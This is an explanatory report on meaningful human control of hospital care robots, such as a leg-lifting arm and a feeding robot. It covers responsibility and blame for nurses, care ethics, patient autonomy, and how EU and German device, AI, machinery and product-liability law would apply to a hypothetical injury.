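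Grubert and colleagues propose similar tests of handovers. Researchers would change the operator partway through a task, or make the plan unsuitable, then measure how long the handover takes and whether people know whose command the robot is following. They would also show people plans that are technically feasible but wrong for the situation, and count how many the participants spot.

Such tests cannot show how large the difference has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the required level of response depends on the setting, and that a robot in health care should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop. Hospitals must still judge how much harm is acceptable, as they do with drugs and bed rails. Tracing is harder to measure, because a quiz can show whether a nurse understands the arm but can hardly show whether she feels responsible for it.

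### Who takes the blame?

The classic arguments about responsibility for machines come from two philosophers. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly blame the maker or user of a learning machine for behaviour that neither could predict, and he called this a responsibility gap. In 2007 Robert Sparrow made the related argument that, with autonomous weapons, blaming the programmer or the commander may be unfair and punishing the machine makes no sense.

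Tracing is a condition for using the machine in the first place, not a way to close such a gap after an accident. If nobody understands a robot well enough to answer for it, it is not under meaningful human control. A hospital can probably find someone who does for an arm with a fixed list of commands and tested movements. This is much harder for a vision-language-action model, whose developers may be unable to predict what it will do with an unfamiliar patient. They could still answer for the decision to use it and for the limits on its force and speed.

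The opposite danger is that somebody who had no control is blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Sarah fits this description because she gave the order, her name is on the rota, and she was next door when the leg slipped. Some of PfleKoRo's nurses already feared being held liable.

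A careless reading of tracing would make this worse, because a hospital could "satisfy" it by writing a nurse's name on a form. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that reading. For them, the point of tracing is that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and finding a culprit afterwards is secondary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who say outright that people must not serve as scapegoats, borrow a simple rule from earlier research:

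responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and be responsible only for what they have the authority to control. From the next room, Sarah has full authority over the arm, but she may need about 42 seconds to reach Mr M. and can do almost nothing to help him until then. By this rule, she is not responsible for failing to catch his leg in that time, though she may be responsible for leaving the room if she had a real choice.

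The rule also helps identify policies that are convenient for a hospital but that staff can't follow. A hospital could forbid nurses to leave a patient in the arm, then staff the ward so thinly that they have to. After an accident, the hospital could cite the policy as proof that the nurse broke the rules. Investigators should therefore ask whether anyone could have followed the policy on that shift, and how often staff had broken it before without consequences.

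Care staff may be too willing to accept responsibility. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026), caregivers insisted that responsibility for decisions about patients' health should always stay with them. One said staff must be able to "intervene if needed" when a robot helps a patient into bed. Staff must have that ability before they accept responsibility, because otherwise they take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

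### Control as part of caring

Care ethics starts from people's needs and their dependence on one another. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who has written a book on the ethics of healthcare robots, applies it to the design of these robots. On such a view, control is valuable because it lets a nurse notice what a patient needs and respond to it, but a robot can harm the relationship between nurse and patient even while it stays under control.

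A nurse holding a patient's leg feels it tense before the patient says anything. If a robot arm holds the leg, she loses that signal, even if she can stop the arm at any time. A powered suit that supported her back and arms would leave her hands on the leg, but then she could not treat the wound. The robot arm could also improve the relationship between nurse and patient, for instance if Sarah no longer had to strain and had time to talk to Mr M. Whether she talks to him or starts on her paperwork depends more on how the ward is run than on the arm.

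Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the patient's need for attention is a relevant moral reason, so a system that ignores it fails the tracking condition. That reply works, but it extends tracking to nearly everything good care involves, which makes the condition much harder to test. It seems better to keep the standard narrow and ask separately whether a well-controlled robot makes care worse.

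*Relational autonomy with robots* (Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà, 2026), a study of a feeding robot, shows how much the relationships around a machine can matter. It followed nine patients with severely limited movement at a Barcelona hospital for geriatric and palliative care. The robot fed each of them a snack on five days, for 45 meals in all. Three patients controlled it with a button, three by looking at it and opening their mouths, and three used a version that also spoke.

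The patients had very little to decide. At first they could eat only skimmed yogurt, because custard ran off the spoon. Setting up usually took about 20 minutes and sometimes 45, often with several onlookers in a shared room. Eating half to three-quarters of a pot then took at least ten minutes. Still, the patients said the robot was good for their autonomy and well-being, with no noticeable difference between versions.

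Vallès-Peris and colleagues explain this with relational autonomy, the idea that people become able to lead their own lives through their relationships with others rather than by being independent of them. These patients already relied on nurses, relatives and equipment for almost everything. The robot brought more people into the room, including grandchildren who did not usually visit. When an 86-year-old woman was asked whether she would like to keep eating with the robot, she said yes, "with many people", and made clear she meant the people who came with it.

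Less flattering possible explanations are that patients were pleased to get attention or reluctant to disappoint the researchers, two of whom had helped to design the robot. The paper discusses the effect of being in a study and counts the extra attention as part of the robot's effect. That is fair for a pilot project, but a hospital that buys feeding robots to save staff time would leave patients to eat with the robot and without the company. The study also provides little evidence about unsupervised use, since a roboticist and a nursing assistant were always present, and patients with dementia could not take part.

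### When staff and patients want different things

More control for staff can mean less for patients. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomy". In medical ethics it includes a person's right to decide about their own body, while in AI ethics it concerns how much decision-making people keep and how much they hand to machines. A hospital can therefore have staff make every decision instead of the robot and still give Mr M no say.

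Suppose the patient wants his leg lowered because his hip aches, but Sarah needs it held where it is for another minute to finish the bandage. An arm that obeys only Sarah tracks her reasons but not his. The theory has no rule for whose reasons take priority, so the ward has to set one. If he may refuse a lift, he may also end it a minute early. If lowering the leg would undo the bandage, Sarah can explain this and ask him for another minute, but he decides whether to grant it.

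The conflict can also be about knowledge. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that control suffers when patients and clinicians cannot contribute what they know. If Mr M. says the arm is pressing on a nerve but the display shows normal force, a busy nurse may believe the display. The system then fails to track his pain even though he reported it.

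Strict staff control over robots that fetch things can hinder patients more than it protects them. A woman who cannot get out of bed may want to send a robot for water at night without asking anyone. If a nurse has to approve each trip, she waits as long as she would for the nurse to bring the water. Staff could instead decide once, in the evening, whether she can drink safely on her own and, if so, let her send the robot without approval. Staff would give up some control over each drink so that she could decide when to have one.

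## What control does the law require, and who is liable?

European law sets requirements for care robots as products, such as a working stop function, and duties for the organisations that use them. It does not use "meaningful human control" as a test. The rules that apply depend largely on what the manufacturer says the robot is for, so two robots with the same arm and software can fall under different rules.

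### Medical device or machine?

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as treating a disease or compensating for a disability. A robot that carries blood samples to the laboratory has no medical purpose of its own, so it normally counts only as a machine. The leg-lifting arm is harder to classify because a manufacturer could market it either as equipment that protects nurses' backs or as a device that supports a patient's leg during treatment. The second description makes it more likely to count as a medical device.

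Medical devices fall into four main classes by risk. Manufacturers normally assess their own Class I products, but an independent assessor called a notified body has to approve products in Class IIa and above. EU guidance puts patient hoists in Class I, and a manufacturer could argue that a robot arm holding up a leg is a small hoist. If the manufacturer also claimed that the robot arm treats stiff joints by moving them, the device would probably fall into Class IIa.

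A robot's medical device class matters because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. AI in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product needs a third-party assessment. For medical devices, that means "roughly Class IIa and above", according to a lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. Simple Class I devices are not included, so a robot placed in that class because it resembles a hoist may avoid the stricter rules even if it could break a patient's leg.

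In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) had a similar concern about the first draft of the AI Act, because its list of high-risk uses left out health care. The rule for AI in products closes most of that gap, but not for a Class I arm. They also asked for clearer device categories so that nobody could repurpose a robot without suitable safeguards.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency does not count, but AI whose failure would endanger health does. The same speech recognition software can therefore be a safety component in one robot and not in another. An error that sends a delivery robot to the wrong ward delays a parcel, but one that turns "left" into "right" makes a robot arm lift a patient's wrong leg. The European Commission's *Draft Commission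 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer practical examples, but they date from May, before the definition changed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires a third-party assessment of machine-learning systems that keep people safe and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A delivery robot that detects people with a trained camera model might need one, while a robot with an ordinary laser scanner would not. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a model that stopped learning before the robot left the factory is a borderline case.

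| Robot | Probable category | Is its AI high-risk? | Main source of rules on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm that only supports a leg | Class I device | Probably not | Medical device and machinery law |
| Arm that also treats stiff joints | Class IIa device or higher | Yes, if it is a safety component | The AI Act as well, from August 2028 |
| Delivery robot with a laser scanner | Machine | Probably not | Machinery Regulation |
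| Delivery robot that detects people by machine learning | Machine | Yes, if the system counts as self-evolving | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |

### When the rules start

Several of these rules do not apply yet:

- **After 9 December 2026:** a new Product Liability Directive covers products that come onto the market.
- **20 January 2027:** the Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.
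- **2 August 2028:** the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to AI in products. By then, the European Commission must also have added matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation.
- **2 August 2030:** older high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply too.

The 2028 date has a large exception, which the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private care home could therefore buy a new robot arm in 2031 that never had to meet the AI Act's rules on oversight. The 2030 deadline may protect public hospitals better, although it is not clear which of them count as public authorities.

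The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The July amendment left the AI Act's requirements directly applicable to these devices (Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*). But a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). A hospital that plans to buy a robot arm for 2028 cannot yet know which law will contain the oversight rules.

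### What a hospital would have to provide

Article 14 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice faults, and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, override it, or press a stop button that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

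Article 26 sets out the duties of organisations that use such a system. A hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before first using the system in a workplace, it must inform the affected staff and their representatives.

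The word "authority" could help a nurse whose managers press her to use an expensive robot. If Sarah needs a manager's permission to leave the arm switched off, she has little freedom to decide against using it. "Support" could reasonably include enough colleagues that someone can take over when she is called away. These are interpretations, and a hospital could argue that a training course and a telephone number are enough.

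Article 14 does not set a maximum distance between the overseer and the robot, so a supplier could argue that a nurse next door with a camera view and a stop button has effective oversight. But pressing the button would leave Mr M.'s leg in the air, which is not a safe state if he has a cramp. The Act also requires oversight to match the robot's risk, autonomy and setting, so an arrangement that suits a delivery robot may be inadequate for the arm. Courts have not settled this for AI in products, because the rule does not apply to such AI until 2028.

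Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", the knowledge needed to use AI sensibly, even when a system is not high-risk. The July amendment softened this duty and does not require employers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Sarah's hospital could meet it with a general AI course that doesn't correct her belief that the arm can feel pain.

German rules on operating medical devices are more concrete and also apply to a Class I arm. Only people with the necessary training or experience may use a device. The hospital must normally have them instructed in handling it and, for powered equipment, document that instruction. Users must also check that the device is in working order before each use.

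A different combination of rules applies to delivery robots. For high-risk AI in machines, the July amendment disapplies most of the AI Act and requires the Commission to add selected requirements from it to machinery law. These include human oversight by design, logs and the reporting of serious incidents, but not Article 26. A future delivery robot may therefore have to include good means of oversight, while the AI Act does not oblige the hospital to appoint anyone competent to use them. EU workplace law still requires employers to train staff on their equipment, but it is meant to protect workers rather than patients.

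### Rules on starting and stopping

The Machinery Regulation also affects the leg-lifting arm. A medical device that is also a machine must meet the machinery requirements wherever they are more specific than those in device law. This includes the requirements on emergency stops, which are more detailed than any in device law.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an emergency stop must end the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also "trigger or permit the triggering of certain safeguard movements". Slowly lowering a patient's leg could be such a movement. A designer therefore cannot justify leaving the leg stuck in the air just by saying that an emergency stop has to stop all movement.

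The Regulation allows a machine without an emergency stop if the stop would not reduce the risk. A stop plainly reduces the risk while the arm is lifting a patient's leg, even if, as a supplier might point out, it does nothing once the arm is holding the leg still.

If the power or network fails, the machine must not drop anything it is holding, and a stopped part must not drift dangerously. Medical device law adds that equipment must warn users when a battery that the patient's safety depends on is critically low. The PfleKoRo nurse wanted more than a warning; she asked for enough reserve power to lower the leg.

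Starting the arm by voice may be harder to reconcile with the law than stopping it. A machine may normally start only through "voluntary actuation of a control device provided for the purpose", and a hazardous function must require a deliberate action. Whether a microphone is such a control device is debatable. Even if it is, an arm that starts lifting because Sarah quotes the command to a trainee would not meet these requirements. Pressing a button on a wristband before each order would make her intention much easier to prove.

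For machines that lift people, the Regulation also generally requires that the controls for moving the carrier work only while somebody keeps them pressed. If a shell under one leg counts as a carrier, Sarah would have to say "Lift leg!" and also keep a control such as a pedal pressed until the leg was up.

### Supervising a robot from another room

The Machinery Regulation introduces rules for "autonomous mobile machinery", which travels and works without constant help from an operator. Where relevant, these machines must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a responsible person. This person does not have to watch all the time, because the Regulation describes the task as "remote non permanent surveillance". The machine must not be able to operate while the function is switched off.

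The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it, or move it to a safe position remotely. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. For a delivery robot, the hospital would need a supervisor on every shift and a screen that shows the robot and its surroundings. The hospital would also have to decide who may view camera images of patients in the corridors.

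The Regulation does not limit what else the supervisor may be doing. It requires designers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, but a hospital could still appoint as supervisor a nurse who spends most of the night washing and turning patients. The alert would reach her phone as required, but she might be unable to look at it for ten minutes.

These rules probably do not cover the leg-lifting arm, because a nurse pushes its trolley to the bed and it does not travel by itself. EU law therefore specifies more precisely how to supervise a robot that carries samples than one that holds a patient.

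### What the technical standards add

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation state general aims, and technical standards describe ways of meeting them. Standards are voluntary, but if the EU has formally recognised one, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. No recognised standards exist yet for AI under the Machinery Regulation, according to Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Manufacturers may use recognised AI Act standards in the meantime.

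| Standard | What it covers | Relevance to staff control |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Safe design, including stops and limits on speed and force |
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical medical equipment | Accepts a hold-to-run control as protection against trapping if the operator can see the movement |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 (2017) | Medical equipment with some autonomy | Helps manufacturers describe what the machine does and what people do |
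| BS 8611 | Ethical risks of robots | Covers harms such as loss of dignity or too much trust in the machine |

ISO 13482 has been in use for over a decade. Panasonic obtained a certificate in 2014 for Resyone, a Japanese care bed, half of which turns into a wheelchair. A 2024 draft of a new edition extends the standard to service robots in general, which would suit delivery robots better. IEC TR 60601-4-1 is a technical report and BS 8611 is a guide, so neither sets requirements that a product can pass or fail.

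The PfleKoRo project nevertheless gave BS 8611 some force. A legal expert reviewed the ethical risks that Nielsen and colleagues had collected, and a healthcare researcher and an engineer then transferred them to the project's main risk analysis under ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices. That analysis could thus list a nurse's worry about controlling the arm from a distance alongside a worn cable, and the engineers would have to respond to the worry. After an accident, the analysis could also be evidence of what the manufacturer knew.

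### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from a product's intended use. It puts battery-powered patient lifts in Class I and mains-powered ones in Class II, and manufacturers can usually sell either kind without prior FDA review. A voice-controlled arm could lose this exemption if the FDA considered its technology fundamentally different from an ordinary lift's. The manufacturer would then have to apply to the FDA before selling it. A robot that only moves linen is normally not a medical device.

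FDA device rules contain no general duty of human oversight like the one in Article 14. The agency instead expects manufacturers to study how people might misuse a device and to reduce the resulting risks. A manufacturer of the arm could test, for example, whether nurses walk away during a lift.

Some state laws protect human decisions from AI, but not necessarily a nurse's decisions at the bedside. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to decide whether an insurer may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. It does not give a nurse the right to overrule a robot. If her employer insisted on using the robot, she would have to rely on her professional duties and general employment law.

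### Who pays if Mr M. is injured?

One PfleKoRo nurse told Nielsen and colleagues that if someone did not control the robot properly, "the liability issue is that the nurse is responsible". To see how far this is true, suppose a German hospital buys a newly marketed arm in 2027. Sarah has the arm lift Mr M.'s leg and then goes next door. He gets a cramp and twists, the arm holds firm, and his thigh bone breaks. His losses come to €80,000. He could claim against the manufacturer, the hospital and Sarah.

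#### The manufacturer

Under EU product liability law, Mr M. has to show that the arm was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The manufacturer would probably point to its instructions, which told the nurse to stay at the bedside. Mr M. could reply that nurses on busy wards predictably leave. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", and a focus-group nurse described this danger in 2021. Designers must also remove a hazard or protect people from it before they rely on warnings. If the arm could have yielded to a strong pull or sounded an alarm when Sarah left, a warning in the manual may not have been enough.

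But an accident does not prove a defect. An arm that yields too easily might drop the leg of a patient who only shifts in bed, and a court would need expert evidence on whether a safer design was feasible. How German courts would decide such a case is uncertain.

The new Product Liability Directive applies because the arm came onto the market after 9 December 2026, and several of its changes would help Mr M.

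| Issue | Directive of 1985 | New directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Lawyers disputed whether it was a product by itself | Software is a product, including AI |
| Updates | Manufacturers could usually escape liability for defects that arose after release | They are liable for defective updates, or missing safety updates, within their control |
| Evidence | The patient had to prove the defect and its effect, without EU rules on disclosure | Courts can order disclosure and presume some facts |
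| Psychological injury | Coverage depended on national law | Medically recognised harm counts |

A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, if the product breaks a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may have to show only that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably harmed him. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

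Disclosure helps Mr M. only if records exist, and PfleKoRo's design keeps no live data. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies with the rules. Unless the arm keeps its own log, Mr M. might have to rely on what he and Sarah remember.

Sarah's mistake would not reduce what the manufacturer owes Mr M. If a defect and another person's conduct together caused the injury, the manufacturer is still liable to him for all of it. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

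#### The hospital

The hospital is liable for its own failures and, under its contract with Mr M., for Sarah's. German law also eases his burden of proof. If an injury comes from a risk that the hospital could fully control, the law presumes a mistake in treatment. Courts have applied this presumption to faulty equipment and to patients who fell while a nurse was moving them.

The hospital could object that nobody fully controls a patient's cramp. Mr M. would answer that the hospital could control whether he was alone with the arm. The court would look at whether the hospital had trained Sarah, maintained the arm and provided enough staff.

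Reports of earlier problems could be important evidence. Under EU device law, a malfunction can count as a serious incident if it might have led to serious harm, even if it didn't, and German hospitals have to report suspected cases. If the arm had once let go of a leg and Sarah had caught the leg, the hospital would probably have had to report the malfunction. But if the arm worked as designed and she only just got back in time, there may have been no malfunction to report, even though the next patient faces the same danger.

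#### The nurse

Sarah can be personally liable if she was negligent, meaning she did not take the care expected of a nurse in her position. She would probably be negligent if she left Mr M. in the arm so she could finish some paperwork, but probably not if she left because another patient was choking, especially if nobody else could go.

German labour courts limit how much of the damage an employee has to pay for. For slight negligence she pays nothing, for ordinary negligence she and the employer share the cost, and for gross negligence she usually pays most or all of it. If Mr M. sues her directly, she can demand that the hospital cover its share. The main collective agreement for municipal employers goes further and limits her liability to intent and gross negligence.

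If the court holds both the manufacturer and the hospital liable, Mr M. can demand the full €80,000 from either, but only once. If their shares are 60% and 40%, the manufacturer ends up paying €48,000 and the hospital €32,000. Sarah would pay nothing if her negligence was slight, and otherwise at most part of the hospital's €32,000. The focus-group nurse was right that a nurse can be held responsible, but the hospital or its insurer would normally pay most of the bill. Sarah could still lose her job or face a criminal investigation for negligently causing an injury, and her employer cannot take on those consequences for her.

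Small changes to the facts would shift the result. The following outcomes are likely rather than certain.

| What happened | Manufacturer | Hospital | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The force sensor failed | Liable if the arm was defective | Liable if it neglected maintenance | Probably not liable |
| Sarah left to do paperwork | Liable if a safer design was feasible and people could expect it | Liable for her mistake | Negligent, but labour law limits her share |
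| Sarah left to help a choking patient | As above | Liable if poor staffing left nobody to take over | Probably not liable |
| An update made the arm hold too tightly | Liable for the defective update | Liable if it knew and did not warn staff | Probably not liable if nobody told her |
| The hospital added its own voice software | Perhaps not liable if that change caused the injury | May count as the manufacturer of the altered arm | Probably not liable |

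#### What is still only a proposal

Claims against hospitals and nurses still fall mainly under national law. In 2020 the European Parliament called for operators of high-risk AI to be liable even without fault, but this never became law. In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder directive that would have made it easier to link an operator's fault to damage caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

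Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch recommend universal standards for levels of autonomy in healthcare robots, to clarify who is responsible for what. Such standards could help buyers compare products, but they would do little to settle Mr M.'s case, which depends on where Sarah was. A court would learn more from a record of when and why she left and whether anyone was free to replace her.
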